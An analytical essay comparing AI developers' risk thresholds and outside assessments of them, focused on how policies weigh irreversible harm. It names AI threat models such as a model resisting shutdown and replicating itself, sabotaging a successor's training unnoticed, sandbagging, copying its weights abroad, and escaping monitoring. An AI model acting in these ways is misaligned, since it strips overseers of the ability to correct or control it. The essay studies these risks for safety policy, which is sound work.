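A limit on general capability appeals most to people who worry about mistakes that nobody could correct. The harm thresholds in company policies and state laws do not distinguish these mistakes from equally large disasters that a country would recover from in a few years. Counts of deaths or dollars measure the size of a harm but not its speed or its recoverability, meaning how fully the people or institutions harmed can return to their earlier condition and what that would require.

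### Size, speed and recoverability

On 6 May 2010, US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value within minutes, partly because of automated trading, and regained most of it in about half an hour. The loss was almost ten times OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm, on the lowest reading of that threshold, but it left little lasting damage.

OpenAI's threshold for economic damage would treat the 1995 Kobe earthquake and the 1986 Chernobyl accident alike, although their lasting effects were different. The earthquake killed more than 6,400 people and did about $100 billion of damage. The region's factories were back near their expected output within about 15 months, although the port never regained its place among the world's busiest. Chernobyl killed about 30 people in its first months, and Belarus estimated its own losses over 30 years at $235 billion. Forty years later, the land around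 the reactor is still closed. Chernobyl's early deaths alone would fall below even California's threshold for deaths.

Recoverability needs to be measured separately from deaths, because the number of people a society loses does not determine whether it can rebuild. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The second war would kill only 1 per cent more of the population than the first, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild civilisation and have descendants.

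Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 work on environmental decisions also gives an economic argument for treating irreversible harm separately. Someone who expects to learn more later should give up something now to keep the option of changing course. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause 100 deaths a year for ten years. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, and the expected toll is 100 deaths. If it keeps the model on its own servers and withdraws it after the first bad year, the expected toll is 10. A capability test would give the same result in both cases.

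OpenAI's Preparedness Framework accounts for part of this difference. Releasing a model's weights can trigger a new assessment, in which testers may retrain the model as an attacker with the weights could. This helps measure what attackers could do with the model, but the framework does not set a stricter risk limit for releases that OpenAI cannot reverse.

### The five criteria for a tracked risk

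OpenAI refers to recoverability directly in its rules for choosing which capabilities to track most closely. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI could lead to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
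- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
- **Net new:** existing tools could not produce the outcome without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome happens, its severe harms are "immediately felt", or they are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

Because the last criterion contains an "or", it excludes only harms that are both slow and fixable. An attack that froze a country's payment systems for three days and cost $200 billion would meet it, even if every account was intact when the systems came back. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* described the framework as focused on harm that is "severe, novel, and irreversible", which makes it sound narrower than it is, because OpenAI does not require irreversibility if the harm is sudden.

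A slow harm can be very large and still fail this criterion. Suppose millions of people rely on a model for medical advice, and a subtle error about drug doses kills 5,000 of them over three years before anyone sees the pattern. The company then fixes the error with an update. The deaths are permanent, and there are enough of them to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the harm built up gradually and a remedy was available all along, so the risk would probably not qualify. "Irremediable" in this criterion means that nothing could have stopped the harm from following, which is different from a society being unable to recover afterward.

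Read that way, the criterion mostly identifies risks that leave a developer no time to respond. It makes sense to require more preparation before release for these risks, because monitoring would catch them too late. OpenAI describes monitoring as one safeguard that catches malicious users before the harm reaches an "unacceptable scale", but it works much better against a fraud that grows over months than against a single attack on a power grid.

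The criterion is much less useful for ranking the risks that pass it. A three-day freeze of the payment system and a permanent loss of control over AI would both pass, and nothing later in the framework gives the permanent loss more weight. OpenAI's stricter level, Critical, covers capabilities that create a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. Novelty and permanence often go together, but the damage from a new kind of cyberattack could be repairable within a week.

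Some of the least recoverable dangers are not in the tracked group. OpenAI keeps autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources, among its Research Categories. If a model spread across computers around the world, deleting every copy might be impossible. OpenAI says it does not track this risk more closely because its account of the threat is not yet mature enough. A risk must meet all five criteria to be tracked, so an irreversible risk can be left out because it is hard to measure. OpenAI did move AI self-improvement into the tracked group, calling it a "potentially irremediable" risk because capabilities could accelerate faster than anyone can follow.

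### What OpenAI took from Meta

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which partly informed OpenAI's criteria, set four criteria: an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The last criterion has almost the same wording in both documents. OpenAI added "measurable" and replaced "catastrophic" with "severe".

That replacement removed a reference to recoverability. Meta had described catastrophic outcomes as large in scale, devastating and "potentially irreversible", whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm has numbers but no mention of irreversibility. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework had come closer to addressing irreversibility by including existential risk in catastrophic risk. In version 2, permanence counts mainly in the criterion that Meta devised, which a sudden harm can meet without being permanent.

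### The case of mass persuasion

Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) led with OpenAI's decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI did not say which of its criteria persuasion failed to meet. Persuasion could evidently be measured, since OpenAI had tested earlier models for it and rated o1, a 2024 model, as a medium risk.

Severity is harder to judge. The health research group KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 COVID-19 deaths among American adults between June 2021 and March 2022. If a persuasive model had accounted for one in 50 of the vaccine refusals behind those deaths, that would be about 4,700 deaths, well within "thousands". Human campaigners discouraged vaccination without such models, so OpenAI could argue that the harm was not net new. It could also argue that the deaths came gradually and that better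 public information was a feasible remedy.

Voters can usually remove a government that won an election by manipulation, but not if it uses its first term to take over the courts and the electoral commission. The country might then not regain fair elections for decades. If few people died, whether this met OpenAI's figure for severe harm would depend on how much economic damage followed. OpenAI made one decision about persuasion as a whole, although a vaccine scare and a takeover like this differ mainly in whether people can reverse them.

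The old threshold makes the omission harder to defend. As thezvi pointed out, the beta framework rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. People ordinarily counter bad persuasion by arguing back, but they would mostly fail against a model that persuasive. OpenAI says many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as ways to mark where content came from. Other models arguing the opposite case might help too, but it is an assumption that either remedy would still work against a model OpenAI would once have rated Critical. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

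### Sabotage without victims

Anthropic has the clearest language about permanence. One threshold in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Such sabotage counts even if it hurts nobody immediately. For now, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly to models that AI companies use internally, which could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

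"Substantially" has no number attached. If the existing chance of a global catastrophe were 10 per cent, an extra percentage point would raise it by a tenth, but if it were 0.1 per cent, the same point would multiply it by 11. People who disagree about the background danger will therefore disagree about which acts of sabotage count.

Anthropic is more specific about "irreversible", which it writes "would generally mean unnoticed". If engineers discover that a model tampered with its successor's training data, they can discard the successor and start again. If they never find out, the flaw may pass into every later model. Detection made a similar difference in a case from ordinary software. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of the volunteers behind XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux computers, and hid a back door in it. In March 2024 an engineer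 named Andres Freund found the back door while investigating why his remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Most systems had not yet installed the affected versions, so the repair was little more than going back to an older release.

Still, a developer that notices a problem cannot always reverse it. If a model copied its own weights to a server abroad, its developer might know within the hour and have no way to delete the copy. Anthropic's explanation allows for such cases with the word "generally", but it fits sabotage inside a company much better than escape.

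In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents were probably responsible. Constantin reported that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. The new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which would leave far more of the damage reversible. The severity figures don't reflect that improvement unless it also lowers the expected toll.

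Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models separately, where misaligned models are those that pursue goals their developer did not intend. It counts "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse than it could across many tasks, as reversible, presumably because people can redo the work once they find out. For both kinds of threat arising from internal use, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". One would expect a higher standard for the irreversible threats. If "likely" means 90 per cent in each case, the company would be accepting the same one in ten chance of failure for both.

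### Reversibility in the laws

California's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York and Illinois share, does not mention reversibility or speed. Damage to property and loss of property count equally toward the $1 billion, so files that a company restores from a backup differ from permanently lost files only in cost. A model's permanent escape from its developer's control does not count as a harm under the definition if it has hurt nobody and damaged nothing.

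European law refers to reversibility in two places. One is the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. Read literally, this covers only disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the operators restored it by hand within hours. If an AI model had caused that blackout, it would have been serious but not irreversible on this reading. An attack that destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, would more plausibly count as irreversible. The shorter blackout could still be reportable under other parts of the definition if it caused a death or serious harm to property.

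Under the Code of Practice, irreversible disruption of infrastructure also has the shortest reporting deadline, two days, compared with ten for a death. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, to the authorities within five days. Stolen weights cannot be taken back, and signatories, unlike developers in California, must report the theft even if no one has been hurt.

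The Code's other reference to irreversibility is in its guidance on finding systemic risks beyond the four that every signatory must assess. Its list of features that can contribute to a risk being systemic separates two that OpenAI joins with an "or". One is high velocity, when harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond. The other is harm that would be difficult or impossible to reverse, because it is permanent or would take extraordinary effort, money or time to put right. A signatory can therefore use permanence as a reason to put a risk on its list, but the Code has no rule for how much permanence should count when the signatory later decides whether that risk is acceptable.

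### An epidemic and a loss of control

Suppose a developer's model could fail in two ways over the next year (the figures are invented). Failure A is an epidemic with a one in 1,000 chance of happening. It would kill 10,000 people, after which society would recover. Failure B is an irreversible loss of control over AI systems, with a one in 10,000 chance of happening. It would kill nobody at first, but it would add one percentage point to the chance of a later catastrophe that kills a billion people.

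Epidemic: 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths

Loss of control: 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

The loss of control is 100 times worse on this measure, yet only the epidemic plainly meets a death-count threshold. Its death toll exceeds OpenAI's threshold and, if a weapon caused it, the one in California's SB 53. The loss of control would fall under SB 53 only if a one in a million chance of a billion deaths counted as a "foreseeable and material" risk. Anthropic's policy gives nearly the reverse result. The loss of control meets the sabotage threshold if a percentage point counts as substantial and a model's sabotage is the cause, while an epidemic with 10,000 deaths might not meet the "plain meaning" of catastrophic risk.

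The factor of 100 comes from both the size of the later catastrophe and its irreversibility. If people had a 90 per cent chance of noticing the loss of control and reversing it before it did any harm, its expected toll would fall from 1,000 deaths to 100. At 99 per cent it would fall to 10, the same as the epidemic's. This calculation of expected deaths includes recoverability only as the chance of reversing the loss of control before anyone dies. It leaves out whether the survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, which also matters.

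### A weighted budget

A developer could take account of both by setting itself an annual budget for risk. Each possible failure would use up some of the budget, according to this formula:

charge = probability × deaths × recoverability weight

The weight might be 1 if society would recover within a few years, 3 if recovery would take a generation and 10 if society would never recover. Here the developer adds an attack on a power grid and a radiological attack that leaves part of a city uninhabitable for decades.

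| Failure | Chance in a year | Deaths | Expected deaths | Weight | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Attack on a power grid | 1 in 200 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Radiological attack | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The chance shown for loss of control is the chance that it leads to the billion deaths. Suppose the budget is 50. If the developer leaves out the weights and counts only failures with immediate victims, the total is 17, which is well within the budget even if the developer has done nothing about loss of control. If it includes the delayed deaths, it has to cut the risk of loss of control by about 97 per cent, or by about 99.7 per cent with the weights as well. Most of the required cut comes from counting the delayed deaths rather than from the weights.

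The weights matter more when the risks are closer together. The grid attack has more expected deaths than the radiological attack, but the radiological attack takes more of the budget once its lasting damage counts. With a weight of 2 instead of 3, the grid attack would take more.

### The objection that the weights are guesses

Nobody has measured how much worse a permanent harm is than a repairable one, and a weight of 10 is no better supported than 4 or 500. A developer could choose weights that suit the model it wants to release. The percentage point in the loss-of-control case is also a guess. If it were 1,000 times too high, the expected toll would be 1 death instead of 1,000. With a weight of 10, the loss of control would then use as much of the budget as the epidemic, so a lower weight would rank it below the epidemic and a higher weight would rank it above.

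Engineers have long dealt with this problem in failure mode and effects analysis, a method common in car manufacturing. They used to score each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A fault scored 10, 2 and 5 got the same total, 100, as one scored 2, 10 and 5, although the first might kill the driver and the second might only cause a rattle. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the multiplied score with a table of priorities that puts severity first. They kept the individual scores, which are still judgments, but a low score on one scale no longer cancels a high score on another.

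A budget with multiplied weights has the same weakness, and very large stakes make it worse, because anyone who can imagine a big enough catastrophe can make it dominate the total, however unlikely it is. A one in a trillion chance of losing every future generation would outweigh the epidemic if we expected those generations to include more than 10 trillion people.

Separate limits would avoid some of this. The developer could keep a budget for harms that society would recover from and set a maximum probability for those it would not, without trading one off against the other. American nuclear regulators do something similar. Their figure for a large release of radiation is 100 times stricter than their figure for core damage. Three Mile Island, unlike Chernobyl, had a containment building, which held when the core partly melted in 1979, and the accident resulted in the loss of a reactor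 and a long clean-up.

If an AI developer set its maximum probability for an irreversible loss of control at one in a million a year, the example above would exceed it by a factor of 100, whatever weight anyone put on permanence. The developer would still have to estimate the probability and decide what counts as irreversible. But it would no longer need to know whether a permanent loss is 10 or 500 times worse than a repairable one, and a critic could dispute its estimate for loss of control without first agreeing on how much it matters that a city can be rebuilt.

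## How independent assessors have judged the thresholds

Outsiders can dispute a developer's risk limit only if the developer has written it down. In December 2025 SaferAI, the French nonprofit that had proposed its own scheme for risk thresholds earlier that year, scored the policies of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most of the policies described in words the harms they were meant to prevent, but none stated a limit that gave both a severity and a probability in numbers.

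### The marks for risk tolerance

SaferAI marked each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, which cover how it identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. One researcher gave the initial marks for governance and another for the other three areas, and two more then checked all 780 marks. The researchers assessed only the published frameworks and gave higher marks for firm wording such as "we will" than for tentative wording such as "we may consider".

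Companies' total scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. SaferAI revised the text in 2026, but its scores for Anthropic still apply to version 2.2 of the company's policy, not the February 2026 rewrite.

Three criteria concern how a company defines its risk tolerance. The first is whether it describes, at least in words, the most harm it would accept in each field of risk. The second is whether it attaches a probability to that harm, and the third is whether it states both severity and probability in numbers. All 12 companies scored 0 on the third. OpenAI's definition of severe harm quantifies the harm, but SaferAI could not tell what probability of that harm OpenAI would accept.

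| Developer | Tolerance described in words | Probability attached | Setting a tolerance, combined | Total for the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 7% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 16% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
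| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

The combined mark also covers how a company set its risk tolerance, for example by consulting the public or regulators. Google DeepMind was the only company to score anything for consultation. It got 10 per cent because it mentioned outside research and information from industry forums.

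Some of the 10s are hard to defend. OpenAI and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, got 10 for partly numerical definitions of severe harm. Meta got 10 for saying it hoped its policy would encourage research on quantifying risks. xAI got 0, although its figures of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion are more exact than OpenAI's. None of the four companies gave a probability, so if OpenAI deserved 10, xAI did too. The difference changes the total by only about a quarter of a point, but it shows that the marks depend heavily on judgment, even though they look precise.

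### Whether the scoring favours numbers

A company can rank highly without setting a figure for harm. Meta, which set no minimum number of victims, ranked first for setting a risk tolerance because it listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent. Anthropic, which also set no figure, ranked first overall.

OpenAI's total would rise from 33 to about 38 per cent if it published the yearly chance of severe harm it accepts and got full marks on both numerical criteria. A company that declared a 10 per cent yearly chance of 1,000 deaths acceptable would meet those criteria as well as one that declared one in a million. SaferAI acknowledges that it checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one. One criterion does cover whether companies justify a tolerance looser than those of other industries, such as nuclear power, but it contributes less than one point to the total. Another, worth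 about three points, requires proof that safeguards keep the risk below the tolerance, which is easier to supply if the tolerance is high.

Anthropic scored 100 per cent for its testing schedule because it specified both a time period and an increase in computing power, even though it had doubled that period in 2024. Its promise to pause if safeguards were not ready, which it dropped in 2026, had earned 50 per cent on a criterion worth 3.25 points. If the rest of the marking stayed the same, losing all credit for that promise would lower Anthropic's score by about 1.6 points, leaving it roughly level with OpenAI.

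SaferAI also grades companies against criteria from its own scheme, published in 2025, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the scheme's authors worked on the assessment too. A developer loses marks if it rejects the scheme's central idea, that a tolerance should be a probability, whatever it does instead. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

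### Whether anyone could test the thresholds

Complaints that the thresholds are too vague to check go back to the first of these policies, which Anthropic published in 2023. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from an American think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared that policy with British government guidance. It gave written judgments, without scores, on seven of the recommended practices it considered essential. It called the policy a commendable first step but argued that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the thresholds for misuse. A model reached ASL-3 if it caused a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and would provisionally reach ASL-4 if AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons.

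Another problem with the provisional ASL-4 threshold was that it depended on the level of risk without AI. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited an estimate that, without AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was above 1 per cent. AI would have to roughly double that risk before the threshold applied, and an added risk of 1 per cent a year is 100 times the loosest limit they found in other industries. If the risk without AI rose to 10 per cent a year, the added risk from AI could also reach 10 per cent before anyone had to act. If the risk without AI fell, an unchanged model could cross the threshold.

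They proposed absolute limits instead. For events with 1,000 or more deaths, a model would reach ASL-4 at a yearly probability, chosen by the company, between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion, and ASL-3 at a hundredth of that probability. These limits would apply to the risk before safeguards, so they would determine when a company had to add protections, not how much risk could remain afterwards.

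The paper calls its proposal very tentative, and the proposal does not remove the vagueness, since the proposed limits span a factor of a million. Two experts who disagree about what counts as a "significant increase" will probably also disagree about whether a model's risk is one in 100,000. A rough estimate could still settle some cases. In the pathogen example used earlier, the model added a risk of 4 in 10,000 a year before safeguards, above even the loosest limit.

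Anthropic later moved towards some of these recommendations, though there is no evidence that the paper was the reason. It did not adopt a probability, but it replaced the shifting baseline with a fixed one, the online resources available in 2023. By version 2.2 of its policy, it had promised to tell the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and to have outsiders review its compliance about once a year. Those reviews covered whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

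Safeguards are also hard to check. SaferAI gave OpenAI 10 per cent for its security standard because OpenAI did not say what level of security would be enough. It gave OpenAI 75 per cent for describing what its protections against misuse should achieve, such as resisting attempts to get round them. SaferAI wrote that no company sets a measurable standard, such as a success rate below 1 per cent for those attempts. That seems to overlook xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. The rule is measurable, though it may not satisfy a criterion that requires a number at every capability threshold.

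SaferAI gave G42 90 per cent for its security standard. To explain the mark, it quotes G42's statement that it should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation could obtain the model's weights. This is no more testable than the wording for which other companies lost marks.

SaferAI's comparison of successive versions may be more useful than its total scores. In early 2025 Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research referred to a substantial increase in the rate of progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. By September it referred only to "historical rates". The company had also added a provision that let it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. SaferAI lowered the company's score for both changes. xAI's draft of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds, but the final version that August did not. Between the two versions,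 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold on tests of hacking ability. SaferAI accepts that a company may have good reasons for such changes, but neither company had explained them clearly.

### Whether OpenAI encourages "Medium" releases

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a stronger accusation in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes it easy or hard for people to do. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a wall blocks the way. They sorted OpenAI's provisions by whether the text demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action.

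One of the study's main findings is that version 2 of OpenAI's framework encourages the company to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. Version 2 has no Medium level. The finding rests on a sentence in which OpenAI says it is removing the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its operations. That sentence implies that a model below High needs no extra safeguards under the framework, but it does not recommend releasing anything. In the study's own vocabulary, the framework "allows" deployment of such models rather than "encourages" it.

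The evidence from practice also concerns OpenAI's older policy, the beta framework. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI released o1 after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. The beta framework expressly permitted the release of models rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. For persuasion, Medium meant roughly that a model could write as persuasively as a typical human author, and the rating did not imply that a model was close to being able to kill thousands of people.

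A better complaint about the missing Medium level is that a model just short of High now gets the same result as one nowhere near it, unless OpenAI chooses to explain the difference. When OpenAI published a Medium rating, readers could see that a model had moved part of the way towards High.

The study is more persuasive about who makes the decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations and can act without consulting it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review and reverse those decisions, but Coggins and colleagues doubt its independence because they say Sam Altman, the chief executive, helps lead it. They cite the May 2024 announcement that created the committee, but Altman left it that September, a year before the study appeared.

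They also conclude that the framework demands nothing, partly on the grounds that it is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file. By that test, no written policy or statute could demand anything. Their tables of provisions omit the framework's closest thing to a demand, OpenAI's instruction to halt further development of a Critical model. SaferAI scored that instruction at 50 per cent, deducting marks because OpenAI did not say when it would withdraw a model already in use.

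### Where the assessors disagree

SaferAI and Coggins and colleagues often reached opposite conclusions about the same sentences. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 per cent each for its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee because of the duties and powers the framework gives them. Coggins and colleagues noted that the chief executive could overrule the advisory group and might face no consequences from the committee. Both readings are fair, because a company can have the best arrangements in the industry on paper and still leave the decision to one person.

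The assessors also disagree about scope. Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with a catalogue of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and found that OpenAI prioritises testing for only three of the catalogue's 24 categories. SaferAI, using a shorter list of the main dangers, gave OpenAI 75 per cent for coverage. The catalogue includes unequal performance across groups, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, so a policy about sudden mass death would inevitably leave out most of its categories. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought a narrow focus on catastrophe was right for such a policy, because smaller models already cause harms such as discrimination.

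The rankings differ as well. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, with 21 per cent to 20. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, giving them a C and a D respectively, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+.

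The institute's index covers more than 30 indicators, including safety research and what companies publish about their models, so a good grade is weak evidence about a company's thresholds. The institute's main criticism of OpenAI's thresholds was that the company had not explained how it defined them. Two of the index's indicators, for risk governance and for risk analysis and evaluation, have the same names as parts of SaferAI's assessment, so the two assessments are probably not fully independent on thresholds.

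None of these comparisons measures how a company behaves. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limitations, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company that is careful in practice but has a short policy could score below one that makes many commitments and keeps few of them.

### Why the marks for tolerance are so low

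Low marks could mean that companies refuse to adopt existing methods or that the methods do not exist yet. SaferAI suggests that low governance scores mostly reflect refusal. A company that copied its peers' best governance provisions would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20, and banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Copying the best provisions for setting a risk tolerance would score only 23 per cent. Ziosi and colleagues also distinguish between problems that scientists have not agreed how to solve and those where companies have not implemented the agreed solutions.

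A developer without a method for estimating risk cannot show that its risk is below one in 100,000 a year, but it could still say whether that is its target.

Developers and their allies have defended flexibility in general terms. SaferAI cites Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic among those who argue that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. Anthropic made the same complaint about its own old policy. SaferAI accepts that loose wording may suit a policy meant to help a company learn. Such wording works less well in a policy that regulators use to hold the company to account, as they now do in California and the European Union.

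The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. This is a reason to be wary of promising to stop at a certain level of risk. A company could still publish the probability of severe harm it considers acceptable, report when a model exceeds it, and explain why it went ahead.
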